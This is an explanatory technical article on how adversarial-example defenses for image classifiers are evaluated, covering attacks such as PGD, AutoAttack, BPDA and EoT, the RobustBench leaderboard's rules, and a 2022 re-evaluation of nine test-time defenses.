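# Evaluating adaptive test-time defenses against adversarial examples: why there is no agreed protocol

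## Adversarial examples, attacks and defenses that adapt at test time

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Usually the input is a photograph, and changes too small to notice make a network misclassify a cat it had recognised before. Researchers have studied such inputs intensively since about 2013 and have proposed many defenses, most of which other researchers soon broke. Many defenses make a model more robust during training and then leave it fixed. Adaptive test-time defenses alter each input, or the model itself, for a single prediction, to try to undo the attacker's changes. Researchers share a common way of measuring the robustness of fixed models, but they have none for adaptive defenses.

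### Threat models and robust accuracy

A claim that a model is robust is meaningful only with a threat model, which states what the model is robust against. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, and a targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and see its outputs. Carlini and colleagues insist that the attacker should always know how the defense works, but not the random numbers it will draw at inference.

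Researchers usually define the attacker's capabilities by how far the attacker may change an image. The attacker may replace an image x with x + δ as long as the size of the perturbation δ is at most ε. Under an ℓ∞ limit, that size is the largest change to any single value in the image. Most of these defenses have been tested on CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, so an image consists of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually divide by 255. The usual limit of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every number by up to 8 on the original scale, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128.

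An ℓ2 limit instead caps the square root of the summed squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets it at 0.5 for CIFAR-10, which lets an attacker change every value by a little over 2 steps, or a single value by about 127. Carlini and colleagues concede that neither limit describes real attackers well, but they defend such limits because they make the question precise, and because a model that fails within them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

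Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation the threat model allows. A single failure anywhere inside the limit costs the whole image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defense into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

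Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the true label and L for a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the worst allowed perturbation of an image. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing parameters for which even that perturbation does little harm. Adversarial training, which trains a model on the perturbations that an attack finds, directly attempts to solve both. If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the expectation is the share of images misclassified under the worst allowed perturbation, and robust accuracy is 1 minus that share.

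Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size; for ℓp limits the problem is NP-hard even with a single layer. Evaluators therefore run an attack, which is a search for a bad perturbation, and count the images on which the search fails. That count is reliable in one direction only. An image that the attack breaks is certainly breakable. An image that survives may be safe, or the search may have missed. So measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack makes for an impressive defense. (Mathematical certificates give lower bounds, often far too low.)

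The true risk can be much higher than the risk that a given attack uncovers, a difference that Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call obscurity in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They tested PixelDefend, which cleans an image with a generative model before classifying it. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75% under the original kind of evaluation and below 10% under theirs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reduced it to 9% with a different technique. The close agreement between these two results suggests that the 75% reflected the weakness of the original attack rather than the robustness of the defense. Athalye and colleagues observe that a single successful attack is enough to break a defense, so its designer has to show that no attack can succeed.

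Running several attacks tightens the bound if the evaluator combines their results image by image. Suppose one attack breaks images 1 to 300 out of 1,000 and another breaks images 201 to 500. Robust accuracy is 70% under either attack alone. Together they break images 1 to 500, so the evaluator should report a robust accuracy of 50%.

### The attacker's tools

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the basic search. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change makes the prediction worse. PGD takes a step of size α in that direction, clips the result back into the allowed range and repeats:

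$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

The symbol Π stands for the clipping. The attack is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss. The fast gradient sign method, a one-step version, needs less computation but is much weaker.

PGD requires the evaluator to choose a step size, and a poor choice inflates robust accuracy. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts the step size automatically, so the evaluator sets only the number of iterations. APGD starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point found if fewer than three quarters of the recent updates raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped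 improving.

On 43 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the strongest fixed-step variant left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% and APGD left 54.00%, both with the standard cross-entropy loss. Switching APGD to Croce and Hein's new loss lowered the average to 48.53%, a far bigger change than the step rule had made. The loss matters because, when a model is nearly certain of its answer, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to step in. An overconfident model can look robust for that reason alone. The new loss uses ratios between the class scores, which do not change when a model scales all its scores up.

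A transfer attack does not use the defended model's gradients. The attacker computes perturbations on another model, the surrogate, and tries them on the target. For a defense built around an existing classifier, the obvious surrogate is that classifier without the defense. Transfer attacks often work, even between networks with different architectures and training data, but a failed one is only weak evidence that a defense is robust. Uesato and colleagues describe a defended model whose accuracy hardly changed under a transfer attack, although its true robust accuracy was 0%.

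Black-box attacks use only the model's outputs. Score-based attacks use the scores for each class. For example, the SPSA attack that Uesato and colleagues used shifts the image slightly in a random direction and in its opposite, compares the two losses, and averages many such comparisons to estimate the gradient. Decision-based attacks use only the final label. The Boundary Attack, for example, moves along the border between right and wrong labels to find a point closer to the original image, but it needs many more queries. Both kinds of attack can also help diagnose a flawed defense. An attacker with gradients has strictly more information, so if a gradient-free attack does better, Carlini and colleagues take that as strong evidence that the defense is making the gradients less useful without removing the adversarial examples.

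Two further techniques repair spoiled gradients. Athalye and colleagues introduced the first, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), for steps that are hard to differentiate. Let g be a cleaning step and f the classifier, so that the defended prediction is f(g(x)). The attacker runs g normally on the forward pass, but replaces it with a simple function that behaves similarly when computing the gradient. A cleaning step is supposed to change the image only a little, so g(x) ≈ x, and the simplest substitute is the identity. The attacker then takes the gradient of f at the cleaned image and applies it to the original one. The direction is slightly wrong at every step, but it is usually good enough over many steps. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against PixelDefend.

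Expectation over Transformation (EoT) deals with randomness. If a defense adds fresh noise on every run, the gradient from one run may point almost anywhere. The attacker runs the defense several times on the same image and averages. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, join the two techniques into a single attack on a randomised cleaning step T:

$$\Delta(x,y) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \nabla_{\hat{x}_h} L\left(\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} f(\hat{x}_h),\, y\right), \qquad \hat{x}_h \sim T(x)$$

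The attacker cleans x independently H times, averages the classifier's outputs over the copies, computes the loss of that average, and then averages the gradients at the cleaned copies. This averaged gradient replaces the ordinary gradient in PGD. Each attack step then requires H runs of the defense, which takes a long time when a single run is already slow.

### Defenses that change at test time

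A static model keeps its parameters fixed after training and takes each image unmodified. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, which remains the main reference on the subject, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) contrast static models with defenses that optimise during inference. Their presentation slides also distinguish adaptive defenses, whose changes depend on the input, from methods that alter inference without adapting, for instance by applying the same set of image transformations to every input. Adaptive defenses are attractive because they could preserve accuracy on clean images by leaving them nearly untouched, while making larger changes to attacked ones.

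Croce and colleagues sort these defenses by what they change. Input purification alters the image before a classifier sees it. DiffPure, the best-known diffusion-based purification method, adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Model adaptation leaves the image unchanged and alters the classifier's parameters, its internal activations, or the running statistics it uses to normalise those activations.

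Four building blocks cut across this division, and each complicates an attack differently. All nine defenses that Croce and colleagues re-evaluated use an iterative algorithm, often gradient descent, and a long chain of steps can make gradients vanish or explode. Seven of the nine also use an auxiliary network, such as a generative model that redraws the image or a detector that scores how suspicious it looks, and a white-box attacker needs that network's parameters too. Randomness, from added noise or the random selection of other images, makes the same input yield different answers. The rarest block, external data, appears in only one of the nine. That defense's predictions depend on a collection of other images as well as on the input, which raises the question of who controls those images.

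In *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021) proposed a purifier simple enough to follow by hand. Its only block is an iterative algorithm, and it needs no training. It works with a classifier f and an incoming image x, which an attacker may or may not have altered.

1. The classifier labels x. Say the answer is "cat", with 60% confidence. The true label is unknown at this point, so "cat" serves as a stand-in, the pseudo-label.
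2. The defense computes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for "cat" and moves every pixel value by 0.15 in the direction that lowers the loss. This is a PGD step in reverse: it makes the classifier surer of its answer. On the 0-to-255 scale the move is about 38 steps, nearly five times what the attacker may use, since the attacker's limit does not bind the defender.
3. It does the same once more from the new point. A value can now have moved by about 76 steps in total.
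4. The classifier labels the shifted image, and that label is the output.

Now suppose that the attacker has already succeeded and f classifies the cat as a dog. Then "dog" becomes the pseudo-label, and the defense raises the classifier's confidence in that label. Croce and colleagues point out that raising a classifier's confidence in its own answer does not change the answer, except in rare numerical accidents. Every adversarial example against the bare classifier therefore also works against the defended one, and true robust accuracy cannot rise. But high confidence almost everywhere flattens the loss and shrinks the gradient towards zero, so PGD fails as it does on any overconfident model. Robust accuracy would therefore appear to improve under a direct PGD attack but not under a transfer attack from f, and Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that their defense fails against the transfer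 attack.

The literature uses "adaptive" for both defenses and attacks, but in different senses. An adaptive defense adjusts itself to each input. An attacker designs an adaptive attack with knowledge of the particular defense, and does the adjusting before sending any image. Either can occur without the other, as when an adaptive attack targets a static model or an attack on an adaptive defense takes no account of it. *Learning to Verify* (2026) uses both senses, proposing "adaptive" detection of adversarial inputs and evaluating it against "adaptive" white-box attacks.

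The label "adaptive" also guarantees little about an attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defenses they examined from leading conferences, although almost all had come with an adaptive evaluation. They needed no new techniques. Designers had often reused an attack built for an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

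### What a protocol is for

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the wish for a protocol, meaning a procedure that specifies in advance the threat model, the attacks and their settings, the test images and how to count results. Its purpose is to make results comparable across papers. Croce and Hein wanted a protocol that would work without fine-tuning for every new defense, because so many defenses had later failed that nobody could judge a new one without an independent test. For static models, their work led to AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, and to the RobustBench leaderboard, which excludes models that optimise during inference.

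Recent work on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, illustrates what happens without an agreed protocol. *ATAC* (2025) introduces a test-time defense and argues that such methods must be tested against adaptive attacks. Its attackers know every component of the defense, including the threshold that triggers the correction. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) computes its attacks on CLIP without any defense and assumes the attacker is unaware that one exists, a setting it describes as standard for this kind of model. Both papers test the same earlier defense, Test-Time Counterattack. If they report different robust accuracies for it, a reader cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the attacker's knowledge.

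Croce and colleagues came closest to providing a common procedure in 2022, but reported that they could not, because each defense had its own peculiarities and the most effective attack varied between defenses. They instead recommended transferring attacks from the static model, trying black-box attacks, attacking the full defense with gradients where possible, using BPDA and EoT where needed, and always building an attack for the specific defense.

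## How RobustBench made evaluation comparable, and which defenses it excludes

Static models have had an agreed test, RobustBench, for several years. Francesco Croce, the first author of the 2022 study of test-time defenses, launched it with a different group in 2020. In the RobustBench paper, Croce and colleagues list the faults of earlier comparisons. Competitions at the NeurIPS conference in 2017 and 2018 had deadlines, so they captured only the best defenses at the time. A platform called DEEPSEC averaged a model's accuracy over several attacks instead of reporting the worst case.

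### One test for every model

RobustBench fixes most of an evaluator's choices in advance. The attacker knows the whole model. CIFAR-10 has a leaderboard for each of the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits, and the same ℓ∞ limit applies to CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. On ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the ℓ∞ limit is 4/255. The maintainers attack all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, too many for an attack that needs a lot of computation, so they chose 5,000 at random once and published the list.

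Designers who want a place on the leaderboard must publish a paper and hand over the trained model, which the maintainers then attack. (The maintainers may temporarily list a model on its designers' word, marked as unverified.) The measured robust accuracy can be lower than the designers reported. For a network described in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), the leaderboard's records give a reported figure of 58% and a measured one of 53.42%. When Croce and colleagues repeated the measurement on one CIFAR-10 model with four random seeds, the results barely varied, averaging 62.82% with a standard deviation of 0.016 points.

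These rules make results from different years comparable. In RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table for ℓ∞ attacks, the network from Mądry and colleagues' 2017 paper has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The best model of late 2020 has 65.87%, and the best of 2024 has 73.71%. Without a common test, a reader could not tell how much of that rise came from better training rather than weaker attacks.

### AutoAttack's four attacks

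AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. In the RobustBench documentation, Croce and colleagues give an example that runs a shortened version on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The model classifies 46 of them correctly before any attack. The first attack breaks 19 of those, leaving 27 of the 50 correct, a robust accuracy of 54%. The second attack breaks one of the remaining 27, which lowers robust accuracy to 52%. A simple PGD attack on the same images lowered it only to 58%.

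The first attack, APGD with the cross-entropy loss, is the most direct of the four, and it caused nearly all of the drop in accuracy in this example. It is less effective against overconfident models.

The second attack, APGD with Croce and Hein's own loss, can still break those models. They call it the difference of logits ratio (DLR), logits being the raw class scores before the network converts them into probabilities. If z_y is the score of the true class and z_(1), z_(2) and z_(3) are the three highest scores in descending order, the loss is:

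$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog", 1 for "deer" and less for everything else. The loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or −0.5. If the network multiplies all its scores by ten, its confidence in "cat" rises to almost 100%, but the loss is −20/40, which is still −0.5. The attacker therefore keeps a usable gradient. The loss turns positive when another class scores higher than "cat".

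The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, whereas APGD looks for the highest loss within the limit ε. FAB succeeds if the perturbation it finds is no larger than ε. At each step, it treats the border between the true class and a chosen wrong class as a flat surface and moves towards the nearest point on it. It can therefore find a wrong label close to the image even where following the loss leads APGD elsewhere. AutoAttack uses a version of FAB that aims at particular wrong classes.

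All three attacks need gradients, so a model with misleading gradients can make all three fail. The fourth, Square Attack, needs only the class scores. It changes the values in a randomly placed square of pixels, keeps the change if it brings the model closer to a mistake, and repeats. On an ordinary model this search is less efficient than a gradient-based attack, but it still works when the gradients are unhelpful.

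None of AutoAttack's four attacks needs tuning for a new model, which makes a standard test possible. However, evaluating one mid-sized CIFAR-10 model took 11.8 hours on a single graphics processor. Weak models take less time because AutoAttack stops attacking an image once any attack has succeeded on it. Stopping early can also make the resulting images misleading in transfer tests.

### Unreliable results and the lowest known figure

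The maintainers learned from one model how AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. The model, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its output jumps as the image changes. Its designers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, with more than ten percentage points of the drop coming from Square Attack after the gradient attacks had finished. Croce and colleagues took this as a sign that the model's gradients were unreliable. They reran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, and robust accuracy fell to 7.40%.

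AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack reduces robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have run. The leaderboard marks such results as potentially unreliable, and the maintainers try further attacks and invite others to do the same. A separate column gives the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has produced. The leaderboard ranks models by this "best known" figure, so an outside evaluator who finds a stronger attack can lower a model's rank.

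That column has changed the picture most for models that add an unusual component to an existing robust network. MeanSparse (2024) suppresses small deviations of a network's internal features from their average. SODEF (2021) passes the features through a differential equation, which a solver has to work out for each image. The 2022 study counted SODEF among its nine test-time defenses. In the tables for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the models they build on have their own entries, which makes the following comparison possible:

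| Defense | Dataset | Base model, best known | Defended model, AutoAttack | Defended model, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on a WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a RaWideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, on a WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| SODEF, on a WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

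Every addition seems to gain between one and five points under AutoAttack alone, but every defended model falls slightly below its base model under stronger attacks. The stronger attack was APGD with BPDA for MeanSparse, and AutoAttack combined with APGD perturbations transferred from the base model for SODEF. These results remove the evidence that the additions help. They don't prove that the additions do harm, since further attacks might lower the base models' figures too. AutoAttack's warning seems to have flagged SODEF but none of the MeanSparse models. The warning compares Square Attack with the built-in gradient attacks, so it can miss cases where only a better gradient attack would succeed.

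AutoAttack looks much more dependable for ordinary networks. Of the 99 entries in the CIFAR-10 table, only four have a best known robust accuracy more than one point below the AutoAttack figure: the two MeanSparse models, SODEF and k-winners-take-all. However, matching figures may only mean that nobody has tried a tailored attack. One entry provides stronger evidence because its robust accuracy is mathematically proven to be at least 32.24%. AutoAttack measured 32.64%, so it overestimated robust accuracy by at most 0.4 points. But that network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly and has little in common with the models at the top of the table.

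### The three exclusions

AutoAttack works without tuning only on models with certain properties, so RobustBench accepts a model only if it has generally non-zero gradients, always gives the same output for the same input, and runs no optimisation loop during prediction. AutoAttack's software also checks for violations of these conditions and warns the user.

Zero gradients arise, for example, when a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32. Values of 113 and 120 both become 128, while 111 becomes 96. An attacker who may change the value by up to 8 can still exploit the jump between 111 and 113, but the gradient is zero on both sides, so the attacker can't use it to find the jump. Gradient attacks then fail, and in the maintainers' experience gradient-free attacks are weaker substitutes. BPDA can help, but the evaluator has to choose a suitable approximation for each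 defense, which is hard to standardise. Croce and colleagues see little loss in this exclusion because they know of no defense that relies only on zero gradients and achieves competitive robustness.

Randomness causes two problems. It makes gradients noisy, and Croce and colleagues cite Tramèr and colleagues as evidence that EoT isn't always enough to overcome the noise. It also makes robust accuracy ambiguous, because the usual definition doesn't settle whether to count an altered image as correctly classified if the model labels it correctly on seven runs out of ten. The maintainers concede that randomness can improve robustness and that some mathematical certificates depend on it.

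RobustBench excludes defenses that run an optimisation loop at inference, because the loop makes computing gradients through the whole defense very difficult or extremely compute-intensive. Evaluators have usually had to attack such defenses with combinations of loss functions written by hand for each one. This rule excludes most adaptive test-time defenses. Many of them also use randomness, which RobustBench excludes too, so allowing loops alone would not make them eligible.

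The maintainers promised to lift some or all of these exclusions if a reliable standard evaluation method became available, and they named test-time adaptation as a possible direction for future work. This condition is hard to meet because the method would have to work across many defenses that its designers had not seen.

AutoAttack already has a variant for randomised models, but it does not meet that condition. It keeps only the two APGD attacks and averages each gradient over 20 runs of the model, as in EoT. With 100 attack steps, each attack needs 2,000 gradient computations per image. If the defense is very noisy, 20 runs may be too few to find a useful direction. The variant also omits Square Attack, so it cannot make the comparison that triggers AutoAttack's warning. Even if it handles a purifier's noise well, it needs usable gradients through the defense, which a purifier that also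 runs an optimisation loop may not provide.

### Reliability before openness

Croce and colleagues argue that a leaderboard has to be reliable before it can be open to every kind of defense. Defenses that break the three rules have often made gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. If the leaderboard accepted them after testing with an unsuitable attack, it would list inflated figures alongside sound ones, and researchers would build on the wrong ideas. They cite an earlier benchmark that had no restrictions and in a few cases reported higher robustness than the defenses' own designers had. The results for SODEF and MeanSparse support their caution, because both were allowed under the rules and a seemingly small departure from an ordinary network still produced a false gain.

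The rules' main drawback, which the maintainers acknowledge, is that they could discourage research on the kinds of defense they exclude. Designers want a recognised score, and adversarial training is the surest way to get one. Croce and colleagues observed in their paper that the best entries were all variants of adversarial training, and the leading models in the current CIFAR-10 table still rely on it. The rules may have caused this pattern, or adversarial training may lead simply because it works best. Readers can't tell which from the leaderboard, because it excludes most competing defenses.

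The rules also admit or exclude defenses based on how they work, regardless of how robust they are. Randomised smoothing, for instance, labels many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, and it has a mathematical guarantee of robustness. In their documentation, the maintainers exempt defenses with such guarantees from their criticism of the excluded kinds, but randomised smoothing still breaks the second rule because its forward pass is random. For defenses without a guarantee, exclusion doesn't solve the problem of inflated results, because their designers choose the attacks themselves and no independent party routinely reruns them. A test-time defense's absence from RobustBench is therefore no evidence that it fails, though the designers' own figure is only weak evidence that it works.

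RobustML, an earlier website, collected designers' claims about their defenses and other researchers' evaluations of them, without limits comparable to RobustBench's on how a defense could work. It ran no standard attack, so a claim went untested until someone volunteered to attack it. Croce and colleagues report that this happened too rarely for the site to give a full picture of recent progress. They created a competing benchmark, but the problem they describe is plausible, because an adaptive attack can take considerable work and the attacker gets little credit if the defense holds.

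RobustBench's maintainers have since moved some way towards RobustML's approach. In 2020 they wrote on the website's front page, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, that adaptive evaluations "cannot be standardized" and that researchers could estimate robustness accurately without them. In later documentation they claim only that accurate estimates are "mostly" possible without adaptive evaluations, and they describe AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary. The "best known" column reflects this, since every model gets a baseline figure even if no volunteer appears, and a volunteer can still correct it.

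### The benchmark in 2026

The maintainers do not appear to have lifted any of the exclusions. RobustBench's website documentation still listed all three in November 2025, with the same explanation. As of April 2026, the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tables for ℓ∞ attacks contained no entries from papers or conferences later than 2024.

The software has also changed little. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, listed the last code change as 31 March 2025 and showed six open issues. The most recent announcement in the documentation was from May 2022, although the maintainers had added models since then. The benchmark is still available as a reference for static models, but its maintainers have extended it slowly, and these two tables do not include the best results of 2025 or 2026.

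Judging by the titles, SODEF is the only test-time defense in either table. It may have qualified because its solver solves an equation rather than minimising a loss, so the third exclusion, as worded, would not cover it. The tables list only accepted models, so they don't show whether the maintainers rejected other test-time defenses. DiffPure is in neither table, but several entries near the top used diffusion models to generate millions of extra training images, and their finished classifiers are static.

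## What happened when nine test-time defenses were attacked again

In a 2022 study, Croce and colleagues attacked nine recent test-time defenses that other researchers had designed. They chose the nine to cover the main varieties. Six had appeared at major conferences, one at a workshop and two only as preprints. RobustBench's maintainers do roughly the same for static models, but Croce and colleagues had no fixed test to run, so they put together an attack for each defense from existing techniques.

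The attacker is white-box and knows the whole defense, including any auxiliary network. All the tests use CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit, which is 8/255 for every defense but one. For each defense, Croce and colleagues compare the robust accuracy its designers reported, the robust accuracy under the new attacks, and the robust accuracy of the static model inside the defense. The static model's accuracy is needed to interpret the other two because a defense that does nothing is still as robust as the model it is built around.

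### The nine defenses and their results

Seven of the nine are purifiers. Anti-Adversaries, from Alfarra and colleagues, needs only the classifier. Hedge Defense, from Wu and colleagues, changes the image to raise the loss for all classes, which is meant to change a wrong prediction more readily than a correct one. AID-Purifier, from Hwang and colleagues, trains a detector of adversarial images and changes the input until the detector's score falls. Qian and colleagues also use an additional network to adjust the image. SOAP and the method of Mao and colleagues change the image to improve performance on a task that needs no label. ADP, from Yoon and colleagues, relies on a generative model.

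The other two defenses change the classifier's internal activations rather than the image. SODEF passes them through a differential equation, and the closed-loop control method of Chen and colleagues corrects them layer by layer.

Croce and colleagues presented these results at the ICML conference:

| Defense | Reported robust accuracy | Re-measured | Static model | Most effective attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
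| SODEF (Kang) | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | Transferred APGD |
| Closed-loop control (Chen), at 2/255 | 34.5% (reproduced) | 5.6% | 0.0% | APGD with BPDA |
| Hedge Defense (Wu) | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | Transfer, APGD with BPDA and EoT |
| Anti-Adversaries (Alfarra) | 79.2% | 66.6% (63.7% under transfer) | 66.6% | RayS, a black-box attack |
| SOAP (Shi) | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | APGD with a variant of BPDA |
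| Qian | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | APGD |
| AID-Purifier (Hwang) | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | APGD with BPDA |
| Mao | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | APGD with EoT |
| ADP (Yoon) | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | APGD with EoT |

The figures for closed-loop control are not comparable with the others because the attacker could change each pixel value by only 2 steps instead of 8. Its designers had claimed about 50%, but Croce and colleagues got only 34.5% when they reproduced the original evaluation, and they used that as their starting point. The difference of about 15 points was therefore not caused by a stronger attack. The re-evaluation of Mao and colleagues' method used a different batch size from the original to save computation, which could affect the result because the defense compares each image with others.

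Every defense scored lower than reported, by 4.7 to 52.5 points. The size of the drop depended heavily on the static model. The five defenses built on a robust model lost at most 12.6 points under the attacks in the table, while the four built on a model with little or no robustness lost at least 28.9. One would expect this pattern if the defenses contributed little, because a robust static model limits how far the score can fall once an attack gets past the defense.

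The ranking changed too. By reported figures, ADP was second and the method of Qian and colleagues fourth. After the re-evaluation, the five defenses with a robust static model took the first five places, in the same order as their static models. Choosing among these defenses by their re-measured figures would therefore mostly mean choosing among static models.

### Why transferred AutoAttack overestimated SODEF

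Kang, Song and colleagues took evaluation fairly seriously in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*. They ran all of AutoAttack on their defense, SODEF, and added a transfer attack as a check. Training gives SODEF's differential equation stable resting points. If an attacker shifts an image's features slightly, they should still settle at the resting point that the unaltered image would have reached.

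For the version that Croce and colleagues re-evaluated, the designers placed this component behind a network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, whose parameters they left unchanged. They published the accuracy under each of AutoAttack's four attacks, with and without SODEF:

| Attack (ℓ∞, 8/255) | TRADES network | With SODEF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.48% | 85.18% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 56.08% | 70.90% |
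| APGD, DLR, aimed at particular classes | 53.70% | 64.15% |
| FAB, aimed at particular classes | 54.18% | 82.92% |
| Square Attack | 59.12% | 62.21% |
| All four combined | 53.69% | 57.76% |

Square Attack is the weakest of the four attacks on the TRADES network, as expected, because it doesn't use gradients, but it is the strongest with SODEF. FAB breaks more than 31% of the test images without SODEF and barely 2% with it. Accuracy under the four attacks combined is also well below accuracy under any single attack, so the attacks break rather different sets of images. By Carlini and colleagues' 2019 rule of thumb, this pattern suggests that SODEF's differential equation made the gradients less useful without removing the adversarial examples.

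The pattern does not appear under the ℓ2 limit, where both versions of APGD do better than Square Attack against SODEF. Accuracy under AutoAttack is 67.75% with SODEF, compared with 59.42% for the TRADES network alone. An evaluator who looked only at the ℓ2 results would have had less reason for suspicion.

A transfer attack should avoid the gradient problem because it computes perturbations on the TRADES network, whose gradients work normally. Kang and colleagues ran AutoAttack on that network, passed the resulting images to SODEF and measured 61.94% accuracy. Croce and colleagues got 60.9% from the same kind of test. Both figures are higher than the 57.76% from attacking SODEF directly, so the transfer test seemed to confirm that the defense worked.

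However, AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails. This is harmless when the evaluator only wants to count the attack's successes, but in a transfer test it means that the second model receives clean images. AutoAttack failed against the TRADES network on 53.69% of the images. It also does not perturb images that a network already misclassifies, which made up another 14.52%. So about 68% of the images in this test carried no perturbation.

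SODEF labels clean images about as accurately as the TRADES network does, so a test of this kind could hardly have given a figure much below 53.69%, no matter how weak SODEF was. The test therefore had almost no chance of showing that SODEF was less robust than its static model.

Croce and colleagues transferred APGD perturbations instead. For every image, APGD can return the highest-loss perturbation it has found, whether or not that perturbation changed the label. SODEF misclassified some of the perturbed images that the TRADES network still classified correctly, and its robust accuracy fell to 52.2%, compared with 53.9% for the static model in their measurement. The 1.7-point deficit is small, but the result removed the designers' evidence for a gain of about four points.

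The same thing happened with the larger network behind SODEF's RobustBench entry. Kang and colleagues measured 73.38% accuracy for SODEF under transferred AutoAttack, above the 71.28% from attacking it directly, but transferred APGD perturbations lowered accuracy to 64.20%. By the same arithmetic, about 74% of the images in Kang and colleagues' transfer test were clean.

AutoAttack has a related flaw when a defense is random. It counts an image as broken once the defense mislabels it, then stops working on it and returns it, even if the defense would label the same image correctly on most other runs. In *AutoAttackFix*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) run the defense 20 times on each candidate image and keep the one it classifies correctly least often. They report that changing only which image AutoAttack keeps raises the attack's success rate against diffusion-based purification by up to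 ten percentage points.

### Gradients from partly purified images: SOAP

A purifier does not know the right label, so Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021), in *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervised Learning*, also train the network on a second task whose answer comes from the image itself. In one version, the network sees four copies of the image, rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and must predict each copy's rotation. In another, it must reconstruct the image from its own internal features. In a third, it must give the same class scores to two differently altered copies of the image.

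Both tasks use the same internal features, so a perturbation that disturbs classification should also disturb the second task. Before classifying an input, SOAP therefore changes it to lower the loss on the second task. It repeatedly moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that lowers this loss, which is PGD with the second loss in place of the classification loss and the direction reversed. The size of the attacker's perturbation is unknown, so SOAP tries several limits for its own change and picks the smallest one that brings the loss to its minimum.

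Shi and colleagues say only that a large loss on the second task "often implies" a large classification loss. This is probably true of perturbations that ignore the second task, but a white-box attacker can look for exceptions, where SOAP lowers its loss on the second task and the label stays wrong. Shi and colleagues anticipated this, built an attack aimed at both tasks at once, and reported that SOAP withstood it. SOAP's reported robust accuracy was 51.02%.

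SOAP purifies an image in steps, producing a series of intermediate images before the final one. The simplest form of BPDA uses only the gradient at the final image. Croce and colleagues also computed the gradient at each intermediate image and averaged all the gradients. When APGD used this average as its direction, SOAP's robust accuracy fell to 3.7%.

The averaging probably helps because the final image alone is an unreliable guide. SOAP moves every pixel value up or down by a fixed amount, so a slight change in the attacker's image can reverse some of the moves. It also selects its limit separately for each image. A direction that raises the classification loss all along the path is more likely to keep working when the path shifts.

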